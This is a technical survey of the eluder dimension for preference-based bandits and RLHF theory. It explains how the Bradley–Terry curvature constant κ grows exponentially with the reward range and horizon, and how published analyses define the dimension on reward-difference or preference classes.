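# Eluder dimension of preference probabilities under Bradley–Terry and other link functions

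## What are a reward class, a preference probability and an eluder dimension?

The eluder dimension measures the complexity of a class of functions. It counts how many times, in the worst case, a learner who has seen an unknown function's values at earlier inputs can still be surprised by its value at a new input. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) introduced it to bound the reward a learner loses by exploring. It is now central to the theory of bandits and reinforcement learning, the branches of machine learning in which a learner gathers its own data by acting.

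Most of that theory assumes that each action returns a numerical reward. People often find it easier to compare two things than to score one, so search engines, recommender systems and developers of language models collect comparisons instead. A comparison depends on the rewards only through their difference, which a curve turns into a probability. Taking the difference and applying the curve produces a new class of functions with its own eluder dimension.

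### Two answers and a preference

Suppose a learner has a set X of possible answers to a question. In each round it picks two of them, x and x', shows them to a person and records which one the person prefers. Every answer x has a reward r⋆(x), a number that measures how good it is. The learner does not observe these rewards. Its goal is to show the answer with the highest reward, x⋆.

This is a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and gets feedback only about those it chooses. In the ordinary version, the learner picks one option and sees a noisy reward. The version with pairs is called a dueling bandit or preference-based bandit. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the framework behind the theory of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that tunes language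 models on human preferences. In that paper's version, each round also brings a context, such as a new question, and the best answer depends on it. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023), the options are trajectories, and a person compares two of them. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in one run of a task. The paper requires the learner to have produced both runs itself, since people may struggle to judge artificial ones.

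Regret measures how well the learner does. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, charge the learner in round t

r⋆(x⋆) − ½ [ r⋆(xₜ) + r⋆(x'ₜ) ]

and add this up over T rounds. If the best answer has reward 3 and the learner shows it beside an answer with reward 1, the round costs 1. A weaker notion of regret counts only the better of the two answers, and the same round would then cost nothing. Under the stricter notion the learner stops paying only when both answers are as good as the best one, and by then the comparison is a coin toss that teaches it nothing. Regret that grows more slowly than T means that the average loss per round goes to zero.

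When there are many answers and few rounds, the learner must predict the rewards of answers it has never shown, which requires some prior knowledge of the reward function. The reward class R expresses this knowledge as a set of candidate reward functions, such as all linear functions of some features of the answer. Realizability is the strong assumption that the true function r⋆ belongs to R. The regret guarantees of Ben Yahmed and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues all rely on this assumption.

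What remains is to connect rewards to preferences. The usual assumption is that the person prefers x to x' with probability

σ( r⋆(x) − r⋆(x') ),

where the link function σ is an increasing function with σ(0) = ½. In the Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry, the link is the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). An equivalent form of the same probability is e^(r⋆(x)) / ( e^(r⋆(x)) + e^(r⋆(x')) ), so the odds in favour of x are e raised to the reward difference. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 3 gives 95% and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%.

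Under the Bradley–Terry model, if people prefer x to y at odds of 3 to 1, and y to z at 2 to 1, they must prefer x to z at exactly 6 to 1. The model also rules out cycles of preference. Wang and colleagues treat preferences that no reward function can reproduce as a separate problem with a different goal, because "the best answer" no longer has its usual meaning.

### The definition

Let F be any class of real-valued functions on a set of inputs. Russo and Van Roy start from a notion of dependence between inputs. An input x is ε-dependent on x₁, …, xₙ if every pair of functions f, g in F with

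√( Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² ) ≤ ε

also satisfies f(x) − g(x) ≤ ε. Otherwise x is ε-independent of x₁, …, xₙ. The eluder dimension dim_E(F, ε) is the length of the longest sequence of inputs such that, for some ε' ≥ ε, every input in the sequence is ε'-independent of the ones before it.

An input x is independent of the earlier inputs if two candidate functions nearly agree on all of them but disagree noticeably at x. Such a pair is called a witness. A learner who had seen only the earlier inputs could not tell the two functions apart, so it could be wrong about the value at x. Russo and Van Roy imagine an opponent, the "eluder", who tries to keep showing the learner poorly understood inputs for as long as possible.

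The tolerance ε applies to the total disagreement over all earlier inputs, so many small disagreements can together exceed it. The order of the inputs matters because each input has to be independent only of the ones before it. With ε = 0 and linear functions, the definition reduces to the dimension of a vector space, which is the length of the longest list of vectors in which none is a linear combination of those before it.

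The eluder dimension has several versions. In *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, Li, Foster and colleagues (2021) fix one function in each witnessing pair to be the true one and let only the other vary. Their dimension is never larger than the original, and they consider it sufficient for all known applications. It is at most the number of inputs, and at most the number of functions minus one.

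### Needles and straight lines

Suppose that exactly one of n answers is good. The class consists of n "needle" functions, where fᵢ is 1 at answer i and 0 everywhere else, so learning that an answer is bad eliminates only one function. Take the answers in the order 1, 2, …, n − 1. At answer k, the functions fₖ and fₙ form a witness because both are 0 on all earlier answers and they differ by 1 at answer k. So all n − 1 answers are surprises for any ε below 1. Answer n is not a surprise, because any two different needles already differ on at least one of the first n − 1 answers. The dimension is therefore n − 1. Russo and Van Roy give it as n, which is exact if the class also contains the function that is 0 everywhere.

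Linear functions behave very differently. Describe each answer by a vector φ(x) of d features, with length at most γ, and let the reward be ⟨θ, φ(x)⟩ for an unknown vector θ of length at most S. There may be infinitely many answers and there are infinitely many candidate functions, yet the dimension is only of order d log(1/ε). Russo and Van Roy prove it by tracking a volume:

1. Let ρ be the difference between the two parameter vectors of a witness, so that ρ has length at most 2S. Let V be the matrix λI + Σ φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ over the earlier inputs, with λ = (ε/2S)². Near-agreement on those inputs gives ρᵀVρ ≤ 2ε².
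2. Disagreement at the new input means ρᵀφ(x) > ε. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is possible only if φ(x)ᵀV⁻¹φ(x) > ½, that is, only if φ(x) points in a direction that the earlier inputs have covered poorly.
3. Adding the new input to V multiplies the determinant of V by 1 + φ(x)ᵀV⁻¹φ(x), which is more than 3/2. After m surprises the determinant is at least λ^d (3/2)^m.
4. The sum of V's eigenvalues grows by at most γ² per input, which caps the determinant at (λ + γ²m/d)^d.

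Together these give (3/2)^(m/d) ≤ 1 + (2Sγ/ε)² · m/d. The left side grows exponentially in m/d and the right side only linearly, so m is at most of order d log(Sγ/ε). With ten features, S = γ = 1 and ε = 0.01, there can be at most about 350 surprises, however many answers there are.

Because the definition tolerates small errors, the eluder dimension can grow logarithmically in 1/ε even when the rewards have only one unknown parameter. An example is the class of rewards θx, with θ between −1 and 1 and x between 0 and 1. The first input is just above ε/2, and each new input is slightly larger than the square root of the sum of the squares of all earlier ones. Each input is then ε-independent of its predecessors. From the second input on, they grow by a factor of about √2 per step, so roughly 2 log₂(1/ε) of them fit below 1. For ε = 0.01, the sequence can contain 17 inputs.

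### From surprises to regret

The link between the dimension and regret is easiest to see when the learner shows one answer at a time and observes a noisy reward between 0 and 1. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give the argument for a finite class R. After every round, the learner finds the function in R with the smallest squared error on the data so far and keeps all functions whose error is within a margin β² of that minimum. If β² = 8 log(|R|/δ), the true function stays in this confidence set in every round with probability at least 1 − δ. The margin grows with log |R| because a larger class is more likely to contain a wrong function that fits the noisy rewards better than the true one.

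An optimistic algorithm scores each answer by the highest reward that any surviving function assigns to it, then shows the answer with the top score. Since the true function survives, the top score is at least r⋆(x⋆), so the loss in that round is at most the shown answer's score minus its true reward. The loss can be large only if the surviving functions still disagree about that answer, which is the one the learner observes next.

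Here the eluder dimension comes in. A surviving function lies close to the true one on all past answers. If it differs from the true one by more than α on the current answer, the two are nearly a witness. A counting lemma of Russo and Van Roy turns this into a limit on the number of such rounds, of order (β²/α²) · dim_E(R, α). Equivalently, if one sorts the rounds by the size of the gap, the k-th largest gap is at most of order β√(dim_E/k). Summing over T rounds gives

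regret ≲ √( dim_E(R, 1/√T) · log|R| · T ).

For infinite classes, the logarithm of a covering number replaces log|R|. A covering number is the number of functions needed to approximate every member of the class. For linear rewards, both factors are of order d up to logarithms and the regret is of order d√T, which Russo and Van Roy note is the best possible up to a logarithmic factor. They also prove a bound of the same form for posterior sampling, which shows each answer with the probability that it is the best one given the data. This bound applies to regret averaged over a prior distribution on reward functions.

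Regret of order √(T log|R|), with no dependence on the eluder dimension, is not achievable in general, although prediction from random examples does have guarantees that depend on class size alone. In Foster and Rakhlin's version of the needle example, every answer has reward ½ except one, which has reward 1. With a million answers there are a million possible reward functions, so log|R| is about 14, and over 10,000 rounds √(T log|R|) is about 370. But a learner that tries 10,000 of the answers has only a 1% chance of finding the good one, and each other answer it tries loses ½, so its expected regret is close to 5,000. If the task were only to predict the reward of a randomly drawn answer, always guessing ½ would be wrong once in a million. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the standard measure of difficulty for that kind of prediction, is 1 for needles however many answers there are. *Model-based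 Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) also finds such measures insufficient for reinforcement learning, and extends the eluder dimension to vector-valued functions.

### Sufficient, not necessary

A small eluder dimension guarantees that optimistic algorithms work, but a large one does not show that the problem is hard. Foster and Rakhlin illustrate this with a "cheating code". Their example has 1,024 ordinary answers with arbitrary rewards between 0 and 1, plus ten bad answers whose rewards, each 0 or −1, encode the number of the best ordinary answer in binary. The eluder dimension is at least 1,023, because the class includes needles (functions that reward only one ordinary answer) and a sequence can leave out the ten code answers. Yet a learner that tries each code answer a few times can identify the best answer and stop exploring. Optimistic algorithms never try the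 code answers, because no candidate function gives any of them a positive reward.

That example needs a different algorithm. *A Unified Model and Dimension for Interactive Estimation* (Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2023) shows that the eluder dimension can also overstate the regret of algorithms already analysed with it. The paper's dissimilarity dimension concerns sequences of functions, each paired with its own best answer, in which every answer earns about the same poor reward under all later functions. The eluder dimension bounds the dissimilarity dimension from above, and the gap can be arbitrarily large. However, the paper's regret bound has a worse exponent, since it grows with the power 1.25 of the dissimilarity dimension, while the eluder bound grows with the square root of the eluder dimension.

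In a narrower setting, a bound of this kind is necessary. According to *Instance-Dependent Complexity of Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a weak variant of the eluder dimension must be bounded for a learner to achieve regret logarithmic in T when an adversary picks the contexts. The cheating code is a counterexample to any such result for regret of order √T. So if moving from rewards to preferences increases the eluder dimension, the guarantee for optimism gets worse, but showing that learning itself gets harder requires a separate argument.

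### From rewards to preferences in two steps

Taking differences turns the reward class R into the difference class ΔR, which Ben Yahmed and colleagues define in the same way. Applying the link to every function in ΔR gives the preference class P, which contains the functions that a learner observes through comparisons.

| Class | Input | Value | Linear example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | one answer x | reward r(x) | ⟨θ, φ(x)⟩ |
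| ΔR | a pair (x, x') | difference r(x) − r(x') | ⟨θ, φ(x) − φ(x')⟩ |
| P | a pair (x, x') | probability σ(r(x) − r(x')) | σ(⟨θ, φ(x) − φ(x')⟩) |

Taking differences squares the number of inputs, because each input is now a pair of answers. It also cancels any constant added to the reward, so no number of comparisons can distinguish r from r + 5. Wang and colleagues allow for this by working with the shifted reward class R̄, which contains every function in R and copies of each lowered by a constant no larger than the maximum reward of a trajectory.

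Applying the link function keeps the same inputs and loses no information, because a strictly increasing function has an inverse, but it changes the distances between functions. Suppose two candidate reward functions give reward differences of 0 and 3 for the same pair of answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they predict preference probabilities of 50% and 95%, so a few comparisons will distinguish them. If they instead give differences of 5 and 8, the gap in reward is the same, but the predicted probabilities are 99.33% and 99.97%.

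In the optimism argument, a recorded preference, coded as 1 or 0, is a noisy observation of a function in P. Least squares on such data gives a confidence set whose width is measured in probability, but regret is measured in reward. The curvature constant κ is one over the smallest slope of σ across the reward differences that can occur, so an error in probability corresponds to an error in reward difference at most κ times as large.

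## Why does the curvature constant grow exponentially with the reward range?

The size of κ depends on how flat the link function is at the difference bound B, the largest reward difference that any function in the reward class can assign to two answers.

### The slope of the logistic function

Differentiating σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) gives

σ'(z) = e^(−z) / (1 + e^(−z))² = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)),

because e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z)) equals 1 − σ(z). Inverting the fraction and multiplying out the square gives

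1/σ'(z) = e^z + 2 + e^(−z).

The reciprocal of the logistic function's slope, 1/σ′(z) = e^z + 2 + e^(−z), is 4 at z = 0 and grows as z moves away from 0. The slope over [−B, B] is therefore smallest at the two ends, and κ = e^B + 2 + e^(−B).

| B | How often the better answer wins at difference B | Upsets | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1 in 3.7 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1 in 8.4 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 99.33% | 1 in 149 | 150 |
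| 10 | 99.995% | 1 in 22,027 | 22,028 |

The exponential growth comes from how the Bradley–Terry model scales reward. Each extra unit of reward difference multiplies the odds by e, so at a difference of B the odds are e^B to 1. The growth rate is different for other link functions. If σ is the cumulative normal distribution, one over the smallest slope is √(2π) · e^(B²/2), which is about 670,000 at B = 5.

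### The chance of an upset

The formula σ' = σ(1 − σ) gives κ a plainer meaning. Take the most lopsided pair that the class allows, and let q be the probability of an upset, in which the worse answer wins. Then

κ = 1/(q(1 − q)) = 1/q + 1/(1 − q).

The last term lies between 1 and 2, so κ is roughly 1/q, where q is the chance of an upset. If the better answer wins 99% of the time, the reward difference is 4.6 and κ is 101. At 99.9%, the difference is 6.9 and κ is 1,001. So κ grows exponentially with the reward difference but only linearly with 1/q, the average number of comparisons needed to see one upset.

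If the lower-reward option never wins, a learner cannot tell a large reward difference from a very large one. The same precision in probability therefore gives much less precision in reward when the probability is near 0 or 1. A probability between 49.5% and 50.5% confines the reward difference to an interval of width 0.04, while one between 98.5% and 99.5% leaves an interval of width 1.1.

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the exponential in earlier guarantees to the step that converts errors in estimated preferences into errors in estimated rewards. This step divides the preference error by the slope of the link at the true reward difference, which in the worst case multiplies the error by a factor of order e^B.

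The number of comparisons needed can grow with the square of κ, because the error of an estimated probability shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) proves that, when learning from a fixed set of comparisons, a number proportional to κ²/ε² is enough to come within ε of the target policy's reward. At B = 5, κ² is about 22,600, and at B = 10 it is about 485 million.

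### One constant under several names

Papers define the constant in different ways, and some of the definitions differ by an exponential factor. The most common source of confusion is the range of rewards. Ben Yahmed and colleagues let each reward lie between −S and S, so two rewards can differ by 2S and κ can reach about e^(2S). Their example of S = 5, with κ above 22,000, corresponds to B = 10 in the table above. A reader who mistook S for B would expect κ to be about 150.

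| Work | Assumed rewards | B | Constant for the logistic link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Yahmed and colleagues | each answer in [−S, S] | 2S | κ, up to about e^(2S) |
| Chen and colleagues | each answer in [−R_max/2, R_max/2] | R_max | about e^(R_max) |
| Zhan and colleagues | each trajectory in [0, r_max] | r_max | κ, about e^(r_max) |
| Wang and colleagues | each trajectory in [0, H], for H steps | H | 1/α, about e^H |

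Definitions of the constant also differ in which reward functions they use. Zhan and colleagues take the smallest slope over every reward difference the range allows, as in the definition of κ above. Ben Yahmed and colleagues take it only over the differences that occur under the true reward function. The second constant is never larger and can be much smaller. If the class allows differences of up to 10 but the true rewards differ by at most 2, it is 9.5 instead of 22,000. A learner given only the class cannot compute this smaller constant in advance.

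Notation also varies between papers. Wang and colleagues use α for a lower bound on the slope itself, so the number of comparisons grows with 1/α², which equals κ². Some of the bandit literature uses κ for the smallest slope, so its bounds contain 1/κ. Foster and Rakhlin use the largest slope divided by the smallest in their regret bound for generalized linear models, in which a link function acts on a linear reward. The largest logistic slope is ¼, at a difference of 0, so this ratio ρ is κ/4. *Eluder dimension* (2026) uses a related constant that compares the curvature at 0 and at −S/2, and this constant is also exponential in S.

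Even with the same definition, exponents can differ because papers bound rewards differently. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies linear rewards and bounds the lengths of the parameter and feature vectors by S and γ, respectively. Rewards then lie between −Sγ and Sγ, so differences can reach 2Sγ and κ² is about e^(4Sγ). Zhan and colleagues compare this with their own factor of e^(2r_max), where r_max is at most Sγ, so their exponent is at most half as large.

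*Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) defines κ over reward differences up to r_max, but its closed form for κ has 2r_max in the exponent and needs correcting before use. The definition gives about e^(r_max), which matches the rate in the paper's later discussion. At r_max = 5, κ is about 150 under the definition and about 22,000 under the printed formula.

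### Rewards between 0 and 1

Theorists often assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Zhu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, for example, both assume that expected rewards at each step are in this range. If a person compares single steps and the link is the standard logistic function, then B is 1 and κ is at most 5.1.

The constant is this small only if we assume that people never prefer one option to another more than 73% of the time. This is a strong assumption, because it means they would choose gibberish over a correct proof in at least 27% of comparisons.

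One way to allow more decisive preferences is to change the scale of the link. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* derives the Bradley–Terry model as a special case of a model with random quality scores, in which a logistic distribution has scale parameter s = 1. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) thus makes explicit a choice that the usual formula hides. With a general scale, the probability of preferring x to x' is

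σ( (r(x) − r(x')) / s ).

Rewards between 0 and 1 can produce a 99% preference if s is about 0.22. One over the smallest slope is then 22, compared with 101 for a unit link and a reward range of 4.6. But each unit of reward is now 4.6 times as large, so the learner must estimate rewards 4.6 times as precisely, which cancels the improvement. The ratio of the largest slope to the smallest is 25 on both scales. Rescaling the rewards moves the constant to another part of the bound but doesn't remove it.

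### How lopsided are real comparisons?

Data on agreement between raters give a rough idea of κ. If a randomly chosen rater prefers x to x' with probability p, two such raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². With rewards between 0 and 1 and a unit link, the probability of agreement is at most 61% for any pair.

In *TaP* (2025), human raters compared answers from two language models to 300 prompts and agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time. That is hard to reconcile with a 61% ceiling, although raters could also declare a tie, so the figure is not a pure two-way agreement rate.

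The rate at which raters disagree also gives a lower bound on κ. Two raters disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the slope of the logistic link at that pair. If they disagree on 20% of pairs, the average slope is 0.1. The smallest slope cannot exceed the average, so κ is at least 10. Different language models labelling the *TaP* data agreed more than 90% of the time, which by the same reasoning puts κ above 20 for their preferences. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports 56% agreement between people judging which of two arguments was better. This gives a lower bound of only 4.5, close to the value of 4 that κ takes when every comparison is a coin toss.

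Average agreement does not limit how large κ can be, because κ depends on the most lopsided pair. Raters who always agree on 60% of pairs and toss a coin on the rest agree 80% of the time overall, yet κ is infinite. Chen and colleagues consider near-certain preferences common in applications of language models, such as questions with a unique correct solution. A single pair in which the less preferred response wins once in a thousand comparisons puts κ at about 1,000, however close all the other pairs are.

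### Longer trajectories

When a person compares whole trajectories, κ can be large even if the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, because the Bradley–Terry model applies to the sums of the rewards. Over H steps, a sum can be anywhere from 0 to H, so B = H and κ is about e^H. This is about 22,000 for ten steps and 485 million for twenty.

κ grows exponentially with the horizon when rewards are dense, meaning that most steps can earn something. A trajectory that is better by 0.1 at each of 100 steps is better by 10 in total, and under the Bradley–Terry model a person prefers it 99.995% of the time. If only the last step earns a reward, the total never exceeds 1 and κ stays at 5.1 for any horizon.

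The exponential growth in H also depends on the assumption that people respond to the total reward with the same scale parameter at every length. If they responded to the average reward per step, the differences between averages would never exceed 1. Converting an error in the average into an error in the total would multiply it by H, which is far less than e^H.

Collecting feedback on shorter segments of a run reduces the exponent. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) divides each run into m equal segments, and a person gives each segment a thumbs up or down. The person rates segments individually instead of comparing them, but the probability of a thumbs up is again a logistic function of the summed reward. With rewards of at most r_max in size at each step, one over the smallest slope is e^x + 2 + e^(−x) at x = H·r_max/m. (The paper calls this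 reciprocal α, but Wang and colleagues use α for the slope.) For a run of 20 steps with r_max = 1, the reciprocal is 485 million for a single rating of the whole run, 150 for four segments and 5.1 for a rating at every step.

Du and colleagues' regret bound contains the square root of this quantity. When the learner instead observes a noisy sum of the rewards in each segment, the number of segments hardly affects the regret. Summing rewards over many steps therefore doesn't produce the exponential unless the sum passes through the link.

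*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to large state spaces and lets the learner choose segments of unequal length. Its bound adds up the segments' inverse slopes, and it is smallest when the lengths are equal because the inverse slope rises faster and faster with length. Two segments of 10 steps contribute about 44,000 in total, while segments of 15 and 5 steps contribute about 3.3 million.

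### Comparing actions

A person can also compare two possible next actions in the same situation. In their reward-agnostic paper, Zhan and colleagues use this approach, which they take from Zhu and colleagues, to avoid the exponential in the total reward. The person judges each action by the total reward that would follow if every later action were optimal. The probability of preferring action a¹ to action a⁰ in state s is

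σ( A⋆(s, a¹) − A⋆(s, a⁰) ).

The advantage A⋆(s, a) is the reward that would follow action a, minus the reward that would follow the best action. It is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. Let B_adv be the largest size it can have. In the bound on the number of comparisons, B_adv then replaces r_max, and κ becomes

κ_adv = e^(B_adv) + 2 + e^(−B_adv).

B_adv measures how much reward a single mistake can lose. It is never larger than r_max, and Zhan and colleagues expect it to be much smaller than the horizon H in general, because a good policy can usually recover from one wrong action. Suppose a task has 100 steps and no single mistake loses more than 2. Then κ_adv is at most about 9.5, while κ for whole trajectories can be about e^100. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, B_adv may be close to H and the approach gains little.

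The approach requires more from the person, who has to judge how well each action would turn out under optimal play. An expert may be able to do this in a familiar task, but the learner queries the person because it does not know the optimal policy. The guarantee also requires the advantages to be linear functions of known features. Linear rewards do not ensure this in general, because an advantage also depends on what happens after the action.

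In the offline paper, Zhan and colleagues allow more general classes of advantage functions but add a "soft margin" assumption, which requires that suboptimal actions are rarely almost as good as the best one in the situations the optimal policy reaches. Otherwise, small errors in the estimated advantages could often lead the learner to choose the wrong action.

Wang and colleagues also allow comparisons of single steps by their immediate reward. This keeps B at 1 for any horizon and does not require the person to imagine optimal play. But the person then has to ignore the later consequences of each action, even when the action earns a reward now but spoils the rest of the run.

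## On which function class do published analyses define the eluder dimension?

The learner observes comparison probabilities, but its regret is usually measured in reward. An analysis can therefore define the eluder dimension on the preference class P or on the difference class ΔR, and published papers do both. κ is a separate factor in the regret formula when the dimension is defined on ΔR, but on P the dimension itself depends on κ, so this dependence is not visible from the formula alone.

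### Measuring probabilities

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, define the eluder dimension on P. In each of K episodes, their learner runs two policies (rules for choosing actions), and a person compares the two resulting trajectories, τ and τ'. P consists of functions f(τ, τ') between 0 and 1 with f(τ, τ') + f(τ', τ) = 1. These probabilities need not come from a reward function. The paper assumes only that some policy π⋆ wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy.

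The algorithm builds a least-squares confidence set for the preference function, with squared radius 8 log(2KN/δ), where N is a covering number of P. It then drops any policy that would lose to some other policy even after a generous allowance for uncertainty, and runs the two remaining policies whose comparison is most uncertain. Regret here adds up how far π⋆'s chance of beating each chosen policy exceeds ½. The preference part of the bound is of order

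√( dim_E(P, 1/K) · log N · K ),

and learning how actions change the state adds a second term of similar form.

κ enters when the paper bounds the dimension for particular classes, not in this formula. If the probability itself is linear in d features, the dimension at tolerance α is of order d log(1/α). If a link function is applied to a linear function, the bound becomes d ρ² log(ρ/α), where ρ is the slope ratio and the lengths of the vectors are left out. Under the Bradley–Terry model, ρ² is about 1,400 at B = 5 and 30 million at B = 10. Chen, Zhong and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches their regret bound in d and K, but only for probabilities that are linear in the features. In that case ρ is 1, so the lower bound is no evidence that the factor ρ² is necessary.

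Two recent papers follow the same pattern. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) measures the eluder dimension of P but requires one of the two functions in every witness to be the true preference function. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) lets M sources label the same pair of trajectories, which shrinks the term for learning the comparison probabilities by a factor of √M but leaves the term for learning the environment unchanged.

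P is the natural class on which to define the eluder dimension when no reward function can explain the preferences. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives one definition for general preferences and another for the Bradley–Terry model, which measures uncertainty about a pair of answers with respect to the reward class. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) uses the Bradley–Terry definition with rewards between 0 and 1, so κ is at most 5.1. It removes the eluder dimension from the regret bound for an objective that penalises policies for deviating from a reference policy.

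### Measuring reward differences

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, assume that ΔR has a finite eluder dimension. Here ΔR contains differences between the returns of two trajectories. (A return is a sum of rewards in which a discount factor γ makes later rewards count less.) Their learner starts with a fixed set of trajectories without rewards and may ask for K comparisons. The final policy falls short of the best one by an error due to the limited data plus a preference error of order

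√( κ · dim_E(ΔR, 1/K) · log(K|ΔR|) / (K(1 − γ)) ).

With everything else fixed, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy is proportional to κ.

The paper computes κ from the slope at 2R_max, where R_max bounds the size of a return. But its rewards lie between 0 and 1, so two returns can differ by at most R_max. With γ = 0.9, R_max is 10, and κ is 485 million when computed at 2R_max but 22,000 when computed at R_max. A restatement of the theorem in the appendix omits κ, but the proof still depends on it.

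The power of κ is also doubtful. The proof bounds the sum of squared errors in probability and multiplies by κ to get squared errors in reward difference. But the link's slope allows an error in reward difference to be κ times the error in probability, so the multiplier should be κ². The analysis can get a single κ by measuring error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected log-likelihood lost by predicting with the wrong probability. For the logistic link, the divergence between predictions based on reward differences a and b is at least (a − b)²/(2κ). Ben Yahmed and colleagues build their confidence set from the log-loss in this way, and its squared radius grows only linearly with the reward range.

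With ten comparisons per task, Yang and colleagues reached an average score of 65.3 on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, against 57.0 for the best competing method. Their practical algorithm replaces the confidence set with an ensemble of neural networks, so the experiments don't test the theorem. The results still suggest that κ in such a bound poorly predicts how many comparisons a task will need.

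### Placing the class behind a link

*Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning with Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) also defines the eluder dimension on the function class before the link is applied. The functions f(x, a, b) compare actions a and b in context x. They take values between −1 and 1, change sign when a and b are swapped, and never produce preference cycles. The paper's main example is ΔR with rewards between 0 and 1.

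To estimate such a function from binary answers, they choose a loss that matches the link. If Φ is a function whose derivative is the link, the loss of predicting d when the answer is y (1 or −1) is Φ(d) − d(y + 1)/2. Its derivative in d is the predicted probability minus the observed outcome, coded as 1 or 0. The loss is the usual logistic loss for the logistic link and a squared loss for the linear link (d + 1)/2.

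The curvature enters through the strong convexity of Φ, which is the smallest slope of the link, 1/κ. The squared radius of the confidence set is

β = 4κΥ + (16κ² + 24κ) · log(4 log(T)/δ),

where Υ bounds the regret of the regression method that makes the predictions, and is of order log|F| for a finite class F.

In each round the algorithm lists the actions that are best under some surviving function. If only one remains, it plays that action and asks nothing. If several remain, the surviving functions must disagree about some pair by at least g, the smallest gap between the best action and any other. The eluder dimension limits how often this can happen. With A actions, the regret is at most of order

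min{ √(ATβ), A²β² · dim_E(F, g)/g }.

The eluder dimension appears only in the second part, which barely grows with T. The first part grows as √T and depends on the number of actions instead. κ enters both parts through β. The second part becomes smaller than the first after about A³β³ dim_E²/g² rounds, which is also the paper's bound on the number of comparisons the algorithm requests. For 5 actions, a dimension of 10, a gap of 0.1 and β = 1, this is 1.25 million rounds. But the formula gives a β above 400 even at κ = 5.1, and the crossover grows with β³. If these constants are taken literally, the first part remains the smaller one for any realistic T.

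### Adding up absolute errors

Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, measure ΔR with a different eluder dimension. Their ℓp version replaces the original limit on a witness's squared differences over the earlier inputs with

Σ |f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)|^p ≤ ε^p.

Setting p = 2 gives the original, and p = 1 requires the absolute differences to sum to at most ε.

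The ℓ1 condition is harder to meet than the ℓ2 condition. Suppose ε is 0.1 and two functions differ by 0.01 on each of 100 earlier inputs and by 0.2 on the next one. The root of the summed squares over the earlier inputs is 0.1, so this pair is a witness under the ℓ2 definition. It is not a witness under the ℓ1 definition, because the absolute differences add up to 1. Every ℓ1 witness is also an ℓ2 witness, so the ℓ1 dimension is never larger than the ℓ2 dimension. *The Benefits of Being Distributional* (2023) proves the same ordering for eluder dimensions whose inputs are probability distributions.

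For the one-parameter rewards θx at ε = 0.01, the ℓ2 definition allows 17 surprises, while the ℓ1 definition allows only 9. The ℓ1 definition requires each input to exceed the sum of its predecessors, so the inputs double at each step.

The ℓ1 version suits maximum likelihood, which picks the function that makes the recorded feedback most probable. The standard guarantee for this method concerns the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions of the feedback, which is an ℓ1 quantity because it is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes. The advantage is clearest when each round has many possible outcomes, as in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022), where the learner sees sequences of observations instead of the underlying states. That paper proves the lemma that turns such a guarantee into a regret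 bound. If the absolute errors of each round's function on all earlier inputs sum to at most b, then the absolute errors of each round's function on that round's input, summed over all rounds, are at most dim₁ · b, up to logarithms and lower-order terms.

For preferences, the argument runs as follows:

1. Maximum likelihood keeps the sum of squared errors in probability below some β, which is of order the logarithm of a bracketing number (a relative of the covering number).
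2. The slope of the link is at least 1/κ, so the squared errors in reward difference sum to at most κ²β.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute errors over at most T comparisons sum to at most κ√(Tβ).
4. The lemma then gives a regret of order κ · dim₁(ΔR, 1/T) · √(Tβ).

This is the reward part of Wu and Sun's bound, which averages regret over a prior distribution. They also apply the ℓ1 dimension to the transition model, which adds a term without κ. They measure ΔR instead of R because comparisons of whole trajectories cannot guarantee an accurate reward for each step.

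The smaller dimension, dim₁, multiplies √T directly, while the ℓ2 argument needs only the square root of dim₂. For linear rewards, both dimensions and β are of order d, up to logarithms, so the ℓ1 argument gives κd^(3/2)√T and the ℓ2 argument gives κd√T. Because a single comparison has only two outcomes, the ℓ2 argument could use the bound in step 2 directly. For the reward term, the ℓ1 dimension therefore improves the rate only when it is below the square root of the ℓ2 dimension.

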